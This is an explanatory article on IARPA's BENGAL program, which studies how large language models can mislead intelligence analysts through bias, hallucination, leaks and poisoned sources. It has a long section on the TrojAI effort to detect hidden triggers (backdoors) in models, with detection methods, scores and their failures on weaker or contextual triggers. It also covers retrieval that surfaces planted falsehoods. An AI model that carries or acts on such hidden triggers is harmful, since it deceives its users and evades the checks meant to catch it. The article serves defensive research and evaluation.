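# BENGAL: IARPA's program on the weaknesses of large language models in intelligence analysis

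## IARPA, intelligence analysis and the start of BENGAL

BENGAL, short for Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, is a US government research program on how large language models (LLMs) can mislead intelligence analysts or leak secrets. Developers train LLMs on large amounts of text to predict what comes next, and people use them to answer questions, summarize documents and write. The program belongs to the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which pays outside teams to do research for the US intelligence community (IC), the government's 18 intelligence agencies. BENGAL has four topics: bias, hallucination (false or unsupported output that a model presents as fact), leaks of sensitive information, and unreliable or deliberately poisoned sources.

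IARPA is part of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the IC. A program manager at IARPA picks a problem, publishes a call for proposals and contracts with universities or companies, which IARPA calls performers. The agency looks for projects that may well fail but would matter a lot if they worked. BENGAL was one of 12 research programs in IARPA's Office of Analysis in 2024, according to the trade publication MeriTalk (Hansen, 2024). Another of the 12, TrojAI, aims to defend AI systems against deliberate attack.

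IARPA started BENGAL in response to familiar concerns about LLMs. In *Using BENGAL to Reveal Large Language Models' Stripes*, the agency listed complaints that critics were already making about ChatGPT, such as inaccuracy and biased or maliciously distorted content, and wrote that the intelligence community was wrestling with the same problems. According to IARPA's *BENGAL Proposers' Day* (2023), the government wanted LLMs to summarize intelligence quickly and put new information in context, while preserving attribution to original sources and making no errors. These requirements are hard for any LLM to meet, and they closely resemble the rules that human analysts already work under.

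### The standards an analyst has to meet

An all-source analyst writes assessments for policymakers and commanders from whatever the intelligence community has collected, including reports from human sources, intercepted communications, satellite images, diplomatic cables, news and social media. The sources disagree, and some of them lie. They also usually don't state the answer to the analyst's question, such as whether a government will fall or a factory is making missiles. The analyst therefore has to infer it, drawing a conclusion that the sources make likely but don't state. Readers often cannot see the raw reporting, so they need to be able to tell from the assessment what is evidence and what is inference.

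Congress wrote the basic requirement into law in 2004, after the September 11 attacks and the mistaken estimate of Iraq's weapons programs. The law requires ODNI to make someone responsible for ensuring that finished intelligence is "timely, objective, independent of political considerations", as ODNI's *Objectivity* quotes it, and that it draws on all available sources and follows proper tradecraft. ODNI implemented this requirement through Intelligence Community Directive 203, which was first issued in 2007 and whose current version dates from 2 January 2015.

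Under ODNI's *ICD 203*, every analytic product in the IC has to meet five standards. Four of them repeat the law: objectivity, political independence, timeliness and the use of all available sources. The fifth brings in nine standards of tradecraft. Analysts must

- describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods;
- express and explain the uncertainty in their main judgments;
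- separate the underlying information from their own assumptions and judgments;
- analyze alternatives;
- show why the product matters to its reader;
- argue clearly and logically;
- explain where a judgment has changed or stayed the same;
- make accurate judgments;
- use visual material where it helps.

The first four are the hardest for an LLM. A fluent summary can break any of them without looking wrong. Suppose a report states that a dockworker, who heard it from a colleague, believes two ships loaded crates at night. An LLM condenses this to "two ships loaded weapons at night." The summary drops the secondhand sourcing, states a belief as fact and adds an unmarked inference that the crates held weapons. That inference may be correct, and the directive allows an analyst to write that the crates probably held weapons, as long as the analyst gives reasons. It does not allow the analyst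 to present the guess as part of the original report.

The directive gives analysts seven bands for the likelihood of an event, from "almost no chance" (1 to 5 percent) through "roughly even chance" (45 to 55 percent) to "almost certain" (95 to 99 percent). In principle, one could test an LLM against that scale by collecting the events it rated "likely" and counting how many happened. Confidence, by contrast, concerns how good the basis for a judgment is. A research note from the National Intelligence University found that the directive had never defined its confidence levels, so agencies and analysts drew the lines inconsistently. The IC therefore has no single definition of "moderate confidence" that an LLM could be trained to follow.

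A companion rule, Intelligence Community Directive 206, covers sourcing. Analysts cite each source and attach a source descriptor, a short account of the factors that affect the source's quality and credibility. Under ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, the descriptor for an intelligence or diplomatic source has to come from the source document, and an analyst who changes it substantially has to indicate the change and give a rationale. Analysts may write their own descriptors for publicly available material. The directive also strongly encourages a source summary statement, which assesses the sourcing of the whole product. These rules are awkward for LLMs, which summarize mostly by rewording. A model that shortens "a source with indirect access" to "a source" has changed a descriptor without recording why.

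ODNI has since begun to address AI directly. In December 2024, it issued a standard for citing open-source and commercial information that also covers services that run on AI, Federal News Network reported. In August 2026, the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence sent the full Senate a bill that would write ICD 203 into law, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The bill would also order a review of how agencies label intelligence that AI has generated or modified.

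### How a language model produces text

An LLM works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the scores become probabilities. The software draws one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text, over and over until the answer is complete. After "The ship left the port of", the model might give "Odesa" 30 percent, "Hamburg" 10 percent and thousands of other tokens the rest. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step:

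P(w₁, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. The software divides each score zᵢ by the temperature T before converting it, so token i gets a probability proportional to exp(zᵢ / T). When T is near zero, the software picks the top-scoring token almost every time. At higher temperatures, it picks less likely tokens more often, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. This procedure doesn't look up where the ship sailed from. Developers train models further on examples and ratings of good answers, which makes true answers more likely, but the output is still a prediction of text. *The Hallucination Problem*, from CASMI, a research center at Northwestern University, explains that developers design these models to capture how people use language, rather than to serve as databases of facts.

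Retrieval is the usual way to give an LLM documents to work from. Software splits a collection into passages, and a second model converts each passage into a list of numbers, so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the closest passages and adds them to the LLM's input along with the question. The LLM then predicts an answer and can cite the passages. The citations help a good deal because the analyst can check whether a statement is grounded, meaning that an identifiable source document supports it. But the passages only change the probabilities of the words the LLM predicts, so it may still blend two reports into one or add a detail from its training. If the best-matching passage is a planted lie, retrieval will still supply it, and the LLM can cite it as a source.

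### A super seedling

IARPA set BENGAL up as a "super seedling", its name for a short exploratory program. The format has two phases of 12 months each, and a team can receive at most $4 million in total. In *BENGAL Program Overview*, Timothy McKinnon (2023), the program's manager, explained the choice to prospective bidders. His main argument was that LLMs were changing quickly and a super seedling gets research started sooner. The aim, according to the slides, is "to take an idea from disbelief to doubt". If an idea gets that far, IARPA may follow it with a full research program or hand it to an agency to use.

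BENGAL is unusual in having no shared task. A shared task gives every team the same problem and the same test, so the sponsor can rank them. In BENGAL, each team proposes its own project within one or more of the four topics, along with its own metrics and targets. It must also find or build its own data, which it must be able to share legally with the government.

Letting teams choose their own tests and targets makes sense in a field where nobody is sure which problems matter most. IARPA can look at several problems at once, and a team with an unusual idea doesn't have to adapt it to someone else's test. However, results from different teams will be hard to compare. Suppose one team cuts unsupported statements by half in its own collection of dialogues, and another detects 80 percent of planted falsehoods in its own set of news articles. These hypothetical figures wouldn't show which team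 did better. Teams also have an incentive to choose targets they already expect to hit. To counter this, IARPA required bidders to justify each target as challenging against the current state of the art, and arranged for an independent team to verify the results. A team's performance in these checks helps the government decide whether that team continues to the second phase.

McKinnon asked teams for software that others could run without assembling it first, including a user interface and documentation, and ruled out research that would not lead to a working prototype. Projects that needed access to classified information were also out of scope. Teams therefore have to develop and test their methods on unclassified material, which gives other researchers at least some chance of checking them.

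### From the call for proposals to the first teams

IARPA began in the summer of 2023 with a request for information, which asked outside experts what they knew about LLM threats. On 25 August it announced a Proposers' Day, an event for prospective bidders, and issued a notice that a solicitation was coming. Nextgov/FCW's *IARPA teases event for large language model vulnerability mitigation tools* (2023) covered the announcement. A draft technical description followed on 20 October, and the Proposers' Day took place on 24 October.

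On 17 November 2023, IARPA published the formal solicitation, *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* (2023). It encouraged bidders to send a short white paper first, so that McKinnon could tell them whether a full proposal was worth writing. IARPA had planned to accept white papers from 27 November, but it moved the opening to 1 December and kept the 5 December deadline, which left bidders four days to submit them. It extended the deadline for full proposals from 19 January 2024 to 29 January and then to 9 February, and answered 42 questions from bidders in the meantime.

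Sources disagree about when the program began. McKinnon's slides gave summer 2024 as the tentative date for the kickoff, and IARPA's fact sheet *BENGAL* (2023), published that December, described a two-year effort beginning in 2024. At a conference in 2024, Rick Muller, then IARPA's director, said that the agency had chosen its performers. Hansen's article on the speech says first that the program had "made progress toward its launch" and later that it "began this year". *CEDAR project aims to reduce LLM hallucinations* (Adams, 2026), a University of Illinois article on the university's share of the work, dates the start of the program to 2026.

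These accounts partly conflict. Most likely, IARPA chose its teams in 2024 and the research, at least at Columbia and Illinois, started well after that. Muller was in charge, so Muller's statement is good evidence that the teams had been chosen, but it is poor evidence that work had begun. Hansen's closing line may only restate IARPA's plan. On the original schedule, a team starting in summer 2024 would have delivered its first software by summer 2025 and been close to finishing in June 2026, when Adams's article appeared. But Adams wrote that the researchers "will deliver" prototype software, and the researchers described methods they were only then exploring. They already had some early findings, so the project had begun before that month.

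The year "2026" may be a slip, or it may be the date of one team's contract rather than of the program. In May 2026, IARPA's news page listed ten stories from June 2024 to January 2026, none of them about BENGAL. The list also lacked an IARPA release from April 2026, so BENGAL's absence from it means little. Adams gives no reason for a gap between selection and start.

How many published results to expect depends on when the program started. If it started in 2024, it would be over by now, and a shortage of published results would look disappointing. If the work started in 2026, the second phase will run into 2028, and the teams have barely had time to publish.

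Two teams are confirmed, one at Columbia University and the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign and the other at the University of Pennsylvania. Kathleen McKeown of Columbia leads the first, with Dilek Hakkani-Tur and Heng Ji of Illinois as co-leaders, and their project, CEDAR, is about hallucination. There may well be more teams, since Muller, in Hansen's account, mentioned performers without naming or counting them. The program's total budget is also unclear. McKinnon's slides gave the limit for each team but no total for the program, and by that limit the two known teams could cost at most $8 million together.

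### IARPA's position in 2026

IARPA remains part of ODNI, within its Office of Economic Security and Emerging Technology. Recruiters called it "an independent activity" within ODNI in a May 2026 notice on USAJOBS, the federal jobs site. Its director is now Russell Miller, a different person from Muller.

The agency has been emphasizing quick delivery of technology to its users more. In April 2026, it released five AI-focused research efforts meant to extract useful information from material such as satellite imagery, circuit designs and online video (IARPA, 2026). In July, it opened an online marketplace where companies can offer finished products to intelligence agencies (IARPA, 2026). BENGAL differs somewhat because it studies the weaknesses of a tool that agencies already want to use, but its requirement for software that runs out of the box fits the new emphasis reasonably well.

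ODNI has been shrinking. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, began a reorganization in 2025, and ODNI's *Fact Sheet* on the plan called the office bloated. On 28 July 2026, the acting director, Bill Pulte, announced a 30 percent staff reduction (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote*). The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director hours later (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Senate confirms Clayton as Trump's next intelligence director*). The cuts cannot explain BENGAL's apparent delay, because the program missed its planned kickoff in summer 2024, a year before the reorganization, and any later effect on the program is speculative.

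Congress seems to want more of this kind of work from IARPA. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, the bill that would codify ICD 203 would also have the agency study how the IC's use of AI could contribute to inadvertent escalation and what vulnerabilities may appear when an adversary's AI systems interact with the IC's own.

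## What the program counts as a threat and how it tests for one

In July 2023, before designing BENGAL, IARPA asked outsiders how to classify the problems that could make LLMs unsafe for intelligence analysts to use. *Characterizing Large Language Model Biases, Threats and Vulnerabilities RFI* (2023) requested "established characterizations" of these problems. The full request, which HSToday reprinted, described faulty LLM behavior as "posing threats to the end-users." This is a slightly unusual way to talk about computer security, which mostly protects systems from attackers. BENGAL is largely about protecting people from the system they are using.

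By October, IARPA had its own term, "threat mode", for a way an LLM can mislead its user, leak information or be turned against the user. The draft technical description for *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* gave threat modes two possible origins. Some are "unintended emergent artifacts" of training on vast amounts of poorly understood text. For example, a model that learned about an African election mostly from Western newspapers may leave out what local voters cared about. Designers build others into a model deliberately. For example, a company could train its chatbot to steer conversations toward the user's employer and current projects.

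Testers will probably find an accidental fault if they ask enough ordinary questions, but a designer can hide a behavior so that ordinary questions don't trigger it. A third possibility, besides accident and design, is that an outsider plants false text where a developer will collect it. BENGAL covers that case under its fourth topic, on poisoned sources.

### Weakness, vulnerability, threat and harm

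IARPA pairs "threats" with "vulnerabilities" throughout its BENGAL documents but defines neither. This section separates four things and uses a hypothetical example to show how they differ.

- **Weakness:** An LLM tends to drop words like "reportedly" when it shortens a text. Anyone with access to the model can measure this.
- **Vulnerability:** An agency uses the model to summarize cables for analysts who don't read the originals, so nobody is placed to notice the missing word.
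- **Threat:** A foreign intelligence service feeds rumors to diplomats, expecting the summaries to turn them into facts.
- **Harm:** A government breaks off negotiations over a troop movement that never happened.

A threat doesn't have to be a person, since rumors can also spread without anyone deliberately spreading them. BENGAL's term "threat mode" covers parts of weakness, vulnerability and threat, which suits a call for proposals but can make results harder to interpret. A university team with unclassified data can measure a weakness quite precisely and simulate a vulnerability, but it can only guess at the harm. If a team reports that a model drops qualifiers from 4 percent of its summaries, the danger still depends on how an agency uses the model.

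Each team must write its own taxonomy of threat modes within the topics it chooses. The bias topic covers output that misleads the user by promoting or suppressing relevant content, as well as the use of LLMs to show analysts other perspectives. The hallucination topic covers catching unsupported output without blocking sound inferences. The topic on sensitive information covers letting LLMs work with material that only some of their users are allowed to see. The last topic covers judging how far to trust a source and getting reliable information from incomplete, biased or malicious sources.

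### Does a bad output have a signature?

IARPA asked teams for technology that would serve as "an analog to 'virus scan' software", and repeated the phrase in its notice of the final solicitation, *BENGAL BAA* (2023). In December 2023, IARPA extended the comparison, writing that BENGAL's tools would probe LLMs for "nefarious code and applications". Two weeks later, in a fact sheet, IARPA wrote only that teams would detect threats and "defeat or mitigate" them. This shorter wording is more accurate, though IARPA may have chosen it just to save space.

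A basic virus scanner compares files with a list of signatures, which are patterns of bytes from known malicious programs. A malicious file contains the same pattern on every computer, so the scanner works without information about the computer's owner or what the owner is trying to do. Once one lab has identified a virus, everyone else can scan for it.

Most of what BENGAL studies isn't code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) explains that a language model consists of ordinary software and weights, the large tables of numbers that training adjusts. Attackers can hide malware in the software or the model files, and existing scanners are the first defense against it. A tendency to slant or invent things is in the weights, so a scanner has no malicious line of code to match.

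Bias in particular has no fixed pattern to scan for, as a virus scanner does with malware. Suppose an LLM writes that NATO expansion provoked the war in Ukraine. This is a good answer if the analyst asked how Moscow explains the war, but a slanted one if the analyst asked for a neutral account. According to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), several participants in a workshop on GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, noted that it is hard to say in general what reducing bias would mean, because appropriate language is "highly contextual".

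Resnik (2024) argues in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models* that bias follows so directly from the design of current LLMs that they cannot avoid it. If Resnik is right, a scanner that labeled models "biased" would be correct about every model, so its results wouldn't help anyone choose between them. A team could still measure how far a model leans, and in which direction, relative to a stated collection of texts, as IARPA suggested in a subtopic. But another agency might reasonably choose a different collection for comparison.

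Similarly, a checker can't identify a hallucination from the text alone. "The reactor restarted in March" reads the same whether it is grounded in a cable from the collection or the model made it up, so the checker needs the cables. If no cable states the claim, the checker must also decide whether it is a fair inference or an invention.

The virus-scan comparison fits hidden triggers much better. A trigger is a word, phrase or other input that switches a model from normal behavior to behavior an attacker chose. The hidden behavior is in the model whether or not anyone is using it, and a legitimate user has no reason to want it there. IARPA had been working on this problem since 2020 in its TrojAI program, so TrojAI is a good test of how well this kind of scanning can work.

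### TrojAI

TrojAI, short for Trojans in Artificial Intelligence, paid teams to examine a finished model and judge whether it contained a hidden trigger, or trojan. The teams had to assume that someone else had built the model and that they couldn't see its training data, as is the case when an agency buys or downloads a model.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested software for detecting trojans in AI models. The evaluators created 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, and released some with labels showing which had them. Teams then submitted their detection software, which NIST ran on unseen models using machines cut off from the internet, and NIST posted the scores on a public leaderboard. It held back another set of models to catch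 teams that were tuning their software to the hidden test through repeated submissions. The first rounds used image classifiers, and later rounds moved to text, reinforcement learning, cybersecurity and finally LLMs.

NIST first scored detectors by cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes. If a detector gave a clean model a probability p of containing a trojan, the penalty was −ln(1 − p). The penalty was 2.3 for a rating of 90 percent and 9.2 for 99.99 percent, although a buyer would reject the model in both cases. Teams spent a lot of effort adjusting their probabilities, and some capped them to avoid the worst penalties. The program eventually made AUC its main measure. AUC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen trojaned model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one, so random guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

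Two approaches to detection did best. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's numbers without running the model. It is fast, but it works best on small models and gets much weaker on large ones. Trigger inversion searches for an input that reliably sets off suspicious behavior. It takes far more computing, and Reese and colleagues judged it arguably the most successful approach. These are its best scores in a selection of rounds:

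| Type of model | Round | Best AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification | February 2021 | 0.93 |
| Sentiment classification | March 2021 | 0.95 |
| Question answering | September 2021 | 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022 | 0.96 |
| Reinforcement learning | July 2023 | 1.00 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 0.99 |
| Botnet traffic detection | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |

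The perfect score on LLMs needs some unpacking. The hidden test had 12 models, each trigger was a fixed string of text that led to a fixed response, and NIST had admitted only trojans that worked more than 95 percent of the time. The result probably wasn't luck, since a detector from Purdue University also scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised version of the round, with no tuning. But 12 models say little about how often a detector raises false alarms. If half of them were clean, as in the program overall, a detector could pass all six and still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 39 percent. (That is the 95 percent upper bound, the f that solves (1 − f)⁶ = 0.05.)

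The evaluators then tried the four top-ranked detectors, all with perfect scores, on 12 LLMs whose triggers worked less reliably than those in the official tests. Performance varied a lot and at worst was roughly the same as guessing. An earlier experiment on question-answering models, also with weaker triggers, had been more encouraging, with a median drop in AUC of less than 0.05. An attacker might well accept a weak trigger if many people will use the model.

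False alarms were a problem throughout TrojAI. Clean models learn shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, and an attacker can exploit these much like planted triggers. The program called these shortcuts "natural trojans". Detecting one reveals a real flaw but does not show that anyone tampered with the model, so a virus-style scan cannot cleanly separate sabotage from bad training.

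Removing trojans was harder than finding them. The program scored a repair by multiplying the share of the trojan's success rate it eliminated by the share of the model's general ability it preserved, so a perfect repair would score 1. The top entry on the LLM leaderboard scored about 0.52. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem and describe LLMs as a "security crisis" for which traditional detection methods are obsolete. A difference in triggers most likely explains how they can say this despite a perfect detection score. The crisis they describe involves triggers such as abstract concepts or the context of a conversation, while the April 2024 round used fixed strings.

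Later work fits this explanation. Microsoft built a scanner that looks for three signs of a hidden trigger. The model's attention concentrates on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, the model tends to leak the examples an attacker used to train it, and partial versions of the trigger often work too. Microsoft tested the scanner on models with up to 14 billion parameters and reported a low false-positive rate. However, the scanner needs access to the model's weights, and it works best when the trigger produces a fixed response.

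*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests the scanner's assumption that sampling enough text from a tampered model will reveal its trigger. The trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional franchise. Of 512 samples, one was related to the trigger, a question about a Harry Potter title, but it would not have set off the hidden behavior. The test covered one backdoor, but one would expect a signature-based scanner to miss this kind.

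A trigger can be easy to detect in a model's internal activity if someone already knows what it is. Researchers at Inria, a French research institute, trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters to switch from English to French or German after a fixed sequence. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), they report using the models' internal activity to separate prompts that contained the sequence from other prompts almost perfectly. But they had triggered prompts to compare with, which a buyer inspecting an unfamiliar model would not have.

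Reese, who managed TrojAI, told SIGNAL Media that he hoped the work would lead to a commercial antivirus system for AI models (*Intelligence Community AI Cybersecurity Program Achieves 'Massive Scientific Impact'*). Such a system now looks fairly realistic for fixed triggers in models whose weights are available, but it would not address most of what BENGAL covers.

### When bad outputs are rare

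About half of TrojAI's models had trojans. In real use, the share of bad models or bad outputs is presumably much lower, so a larger share of a detector's warnings would be false. As an invented example, suppose an LLM produces 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are bad, and a detector catches 90 percent of the bad ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. Many people would call that a good detector.

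It catches 90 bad outputs and misses 10. It also flags 5 percent of the 9,900 good outputs, which is 495. An analyst therefore gets 585 warnings, of which 90 are right, or about 15 percent. In general, if b is the share of outputs that are bad, s the share of bad outputs the detector catches and f the share of good outputs it wrongly flags, then the share of warnings that are right is

s × b / (s × b + f × (1 − b))

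If b were 50 percent, as in TrojAI's collection, 95 percent of the same detector's warnings would be right, with no change in its AUC. For even half the warnings to be right when only 1 percent of outputs are bad, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to about 0.9 percent.

The detector is still useful, because an analyst who checked the 585 flagged outputs would find 90 bad ones, compared with about six in 585 outputs chosen at random. But analysts who see five false alarms for every real one may start ignoring the warnings, and an agency that blocked every flagged output would lose 495 good ones to stop 90 bad ones. So a BENGAL team that reports a detection rate should also report the false-alarm rate, how common the failure was in its test data, and how common it is likely to be in practice.

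### BENGAL's rules for testing

BENGAL's schedule calls for three evaluations in each phase, and each team sets its own target for each evaluation. In the first phase, teams must submit preliminary software and a performance report in months 4, 7 and 10. Independent evaluators, from a government agency or a research center that the government trusts, then either check the test at the researchers' site or repeat it on their own machines. IARPA's draft rules excluded proposals without a workable plan for this step.

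McKinnon also told bidders that a good metric should be easy to interpret and replicate, come with a measure of statistical confidence, stay comparable over time and help a team decide what to change. This is sensible advice, and a measure of statistical confidence would show that a perfect score on 12 models is weak evidence. But the list omits the base rate, so a team could follow all of it and still test on data in which half the outputs are bad.

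Whether a team advances also depends partly on how easily the evaluators can install its software. Teams must declare what access to a model their method needs, and explain why if it needs more than black-box access, meaning the model's inputs and outputs. The type of access matters because many of the strongest commercial LLMs are available only through an online service, so tools that read the weights can't be used on them.

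Methods must also work on other LLMs and on later versions of the same one, and IARPA put research that doesn't meet this requirement out of scope. This may be the hardest requirement to satisfy. TrojAI's detectors often worked on new model architectures, but their performance depended heavily on the type of trigger and on training details such as the learning rate. Adapting a technique from images to text took substantial extra work. Most of the models in use at the end of a two-year BENGAL project also won't have existed when it started.

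### The price of having no shared benchmark

TrojAI could have a shared benchmark because its question had a yes-or-no answer, which the evaluators knew because they had planted the trojans. Nobody has a comparable answer key for whether a summary of a coup is slanted. To test all BENGAL teams the same way, IARPA would have needed at least one test for each topic, and would have had to define a bad inference or a misleading perspective before any team had studied the question. TrojAI's experience with cross-entropy also shows how much effort teams can divert into improving a shared score.

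Besides making teams hard to rank, letting them define their own tests limits what the independent evaluators can check. Each team supplies even the data the evaluators use, so they can confirm that its software gets the score it reported, but not how it would do on data the team didn't choose. In one TrojAI round, several early submissions from a team that included Purdue did very well on the released models and poorly on the hidden ones. A later version did slightly worse on the released models and much better on the hidden ones. Without the hidden models, the earlier versions would have looked better.

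A shared test also lets researchers build on each other's work. TrojAI's evaluators found that combining detectors from several teams worked better than combining detectors from one team. They could learn this only because every detector ran on the same models. The Alan Turing Institute, a British research center outside the program, used TrojAI's data to develop a kind of firewall for AI models, Reese told SIGNAL Media.

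BENGAL could have gained some of this and kept most of its freedom if IARPA had required each team to let the evaluators collect a hidden test set to the team's own specification. That would have cost more and taken time, and there is little time before the first evaluation in month 4.

Other government agencies are moving toward shared tests. The Department of War and ODNI have sought proposals for a common system that connects to AI models and measures them against benchmarks, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek Proposals for AI Evaluation Harness & Benchmark Framework*. NIST has started a voluntary program, AITE, that lets developers compare their models on hidden data, ExecutiveGov reported. Its first three tasks all involve analyzing images, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. Experts can probably agree on the right answers to these tasks more easily than intelligence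 analysts can agree on theirs.

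## Bias that misleads an analyst

BENGAL's first topic is bias, which IARPA defines as output that misleads the reader by promoting or suppressing relevant content. *Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL)* lists cognitive, demographic, ideological, cultural and temporal biases but doesn't give examples, so the ones here are invented. An LLM with a cognitive bias might give too much weight to the first report in its input. One with a demographic bias might quote men's accounts of a protest and skip women's. An ideological bias might lead it to assume, without saying so, that privatization is good policy. A cultural bias might lead it to mistake a routine threat in North Korean state media for a real one. A model with a temporal bias might report a militia's old allegiance because the militia changed sides after the training data ended.

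A summary can be biased even if every sentence in it is true. For example, if a model covers an opposition party's fraud claims at length but leaves out the election commission's reply, an analyst who checks each sentence against the sources will find no errors.

The topic's second aim is to use LLMs to show analysts several perspectives on the same event. As of December 2026, no published study of either aim appears to have BENGAL funding. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (Dugan, McDougall and colleagues, 2026), a BENGAL-funded study from the University of Pennsylvania, is instead about detecting AI-written text. The experiments below address the same problems as the topic but, as far as is publicly known, were not part of BENGAL.

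### Other meanings of the word

McKinnon told bidders that the program was not about statistical bias, by which he meant overfitting and underfitting. An overfitted model has learned its training examples so closely that it does badly on new ones, and an underfitted model is too simple to capture the pattern. Statisticians usually use "bias" more narrowly, for the average gap between an estimate and the true value. A model can have none of these problems and still mislead an analyst. An LLM that predicted the text of Western newspapers perfectly, for example, would have no statistical bias relative to them, but it would leave out whatever they leave out.

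Much research on AI bias is about unfair treatment of social groups. *FairStress*, which the research institute Ai2 released in October 2026, tests for demographic differences in how LLMs defend and explain decisions about people, even when the decisions look fair. BENGAL defines bias by the risk to the analyst rather than to the people the analysis describes. The two problems can overlap, since a model that skips women's accounts of a protest treats women unfairly and misinforms the analyst.

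Many researchers don't say which meaning of "bias" they are using. *Bias is a Math Problem, AI Bias is a Technical Problem* (Ghosh and Wilson, 2025) reviewed 189 papers on AI bias from ten years of leading conferences and found that 155 gave no working definition of the term. Gender was a subject of 151 papers and nationality of only 25, although nationality probably matters most to an intelligence agency. Without a definition, two teams can both report that they reduced bias when they measured different things. IARPA's definition is better than most because it names the person affected and the effect, but it doesn't specify how misleading an output has to be to count as biased.

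An analyst's own cognitive biases are a separate problem, though an LLM can make them worse. An analyst who expects an invasion may ask only for signs of one, and the model will supply them. Sources can also exploit an analyst's mental shortcuts. *BAIT* (2026) tested whether six leading LLMs could find nine features of news articles that do this, using 50 English articles that two people had annotated. Its measure, F1, runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's finds that are correct with the share of real features it found. Given ten examples, the models scored between 0.64 and 0.69 at identifying which features an article contained, while the two annotators scored 0.75 when compared with each other. Locating the passages responsible was much harder, and the best model scored 0.22 against 0.50 for the annotators. So an LLM can usefully warn an analyst that an article is manipulative,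 but it is poor at showing where.

### Measuring slant against a collection

IARPA suggested that teams measure bias relative to a specific collection of texts. Suppose a collection has 100 articles about a coup. In 40 of them, the writer concludes that a foreign government backed the coup, and in the other 60, that the army acted alone. An LLM summarizes each article, and 80 of the summaries contain the first conclusion. Its share has risen from 0.4 to 0.8, so the distance between the summaries and the collection is 0.4.

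With more than two views, one can add up the differences for all of them and halve the total:

d = ½ × Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of articles that take view i and qᵢ is the share of summaries that do. The result runs from 0 to 1. In the example it is ½ × (0.4 + 0.4) = 0.4. Halving avoids counting the same change twice, because when one view's share rises, the other shares together fall by the same amount.

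This metric does well on McKinnon's standards, including the one on statistical confidence. If the 100 summaries are a random sample of how the model behaves, the margin of error on 80 percent is about 8 points, so the distance is roughly 0.32 to 0.48. But the metric can miss serious errors. If 50 articles take each view and the model reverses every one, the summaries still split 50 to 50 and the distance is 0, although all 100 summaries are wrong. To catch such errors, a team would also need to compare each summary with its article.

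A bigger problem is that the collection may be slanted. Suppose a government's own newspapers published 90 of 100 articles about a massacre, and all 90 deny that it happened. A model that repeats the denial 90 percent of the time gets a perfect score, while one that gives more weight to the ten independent reports scores worse. Articles aren't independent evidence either, since 30 newspapers may have reprinted the same wire story. The measure shows how far a model differs from a collection, so its usefulness depends on how well the collection was chosen, and judging sources is itself a hard problem.

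Mixing sources helps to some extent. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) assembled 118 million articles from state media and varied which of them an LLM could retrieve when it answered questions about geopolitical disputes. It built on earlier experiments with Wikipedia, in which answers about disputed territories were most consistent across languages when the pages retrieved were in several languages. Retrieving pages in a single language amplified geopolitical bias. An agency could fairly easily search foreign-language reporting along with English, though consistent answers can still be wrong.

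The team also has to decide which view each text takes. For thousands of texts, it will probably use another LLM, which may have its own leanings. *An evaluation of LLMs for political bias in Western media*, a 2026 study of reporting on the wars in Gaza and Ukraine, calls this "detector bias" and warns that different models may judge the same article differently. If the detector and the model under test lean the same way, the measured distance may be too small.

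In *Perspective Dial*, Kim, Mau and Vesey (2025) tried to measure the distance between perspectives directly, another of IARPA's suggested subtopics. The three work at CACI, a government contractor, and their paper doesn't name a funder. They took a small model of the kind used in retrieval and trained it on pairs of texts to place similar perspectives close together and opposed ones far apart. This worked well on texts by soccer fans. After training, new texts by Barcelona supporters had an average similarity of 0.98 to other pro-Barcelona texts and 0.01 to pro-Madrid ones.

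The method failed on the 2024 US election. After training, new left-leaning texts were more similar to the right-leaning examples (0.62) than to the left-leaning ones (0.53). Before training, they had been slightly closer to the left-leaning examples. Kim and colleagues suggest adding more training texts, which might help, but politics is also a harder subject than soccer because a fan supports one club, while a left-leaning writer may attack the Democratic candidate. The researchers labeled each text according to their own reading, so even a perfect score would only have shown agreement with their judgment.

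### Asking a model for another view

Intelligence analysts already have methods, called structured analytic techniques, for challenging their own conclusions. In devil's advocacy, one analyst builds the best case against the team's main judgment, whether or not they believe that case. In Team A/Team B analysis, two groups argue for competing views. In red team analysis, analysts reason as a foreign leader or group would. In an analysis of competing hypotheses, analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them, looking for evidence that rules any out.

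LLMs could make these techniques much easier to use. A human devil's advocate needs time and may annoy colleagues, while a model can produce ten objections in a minute. IARPA's suggested subtopics include asking how a particular organization would interpret an event, drawing insights from simulated dialogue between models with different biases, and using an analyst's conversations with an LLM to find the analyst's blind spots. A tool for finding blind spots might detect that an analyst has asked 20 questions about a general's military plans and none about the general's debts.

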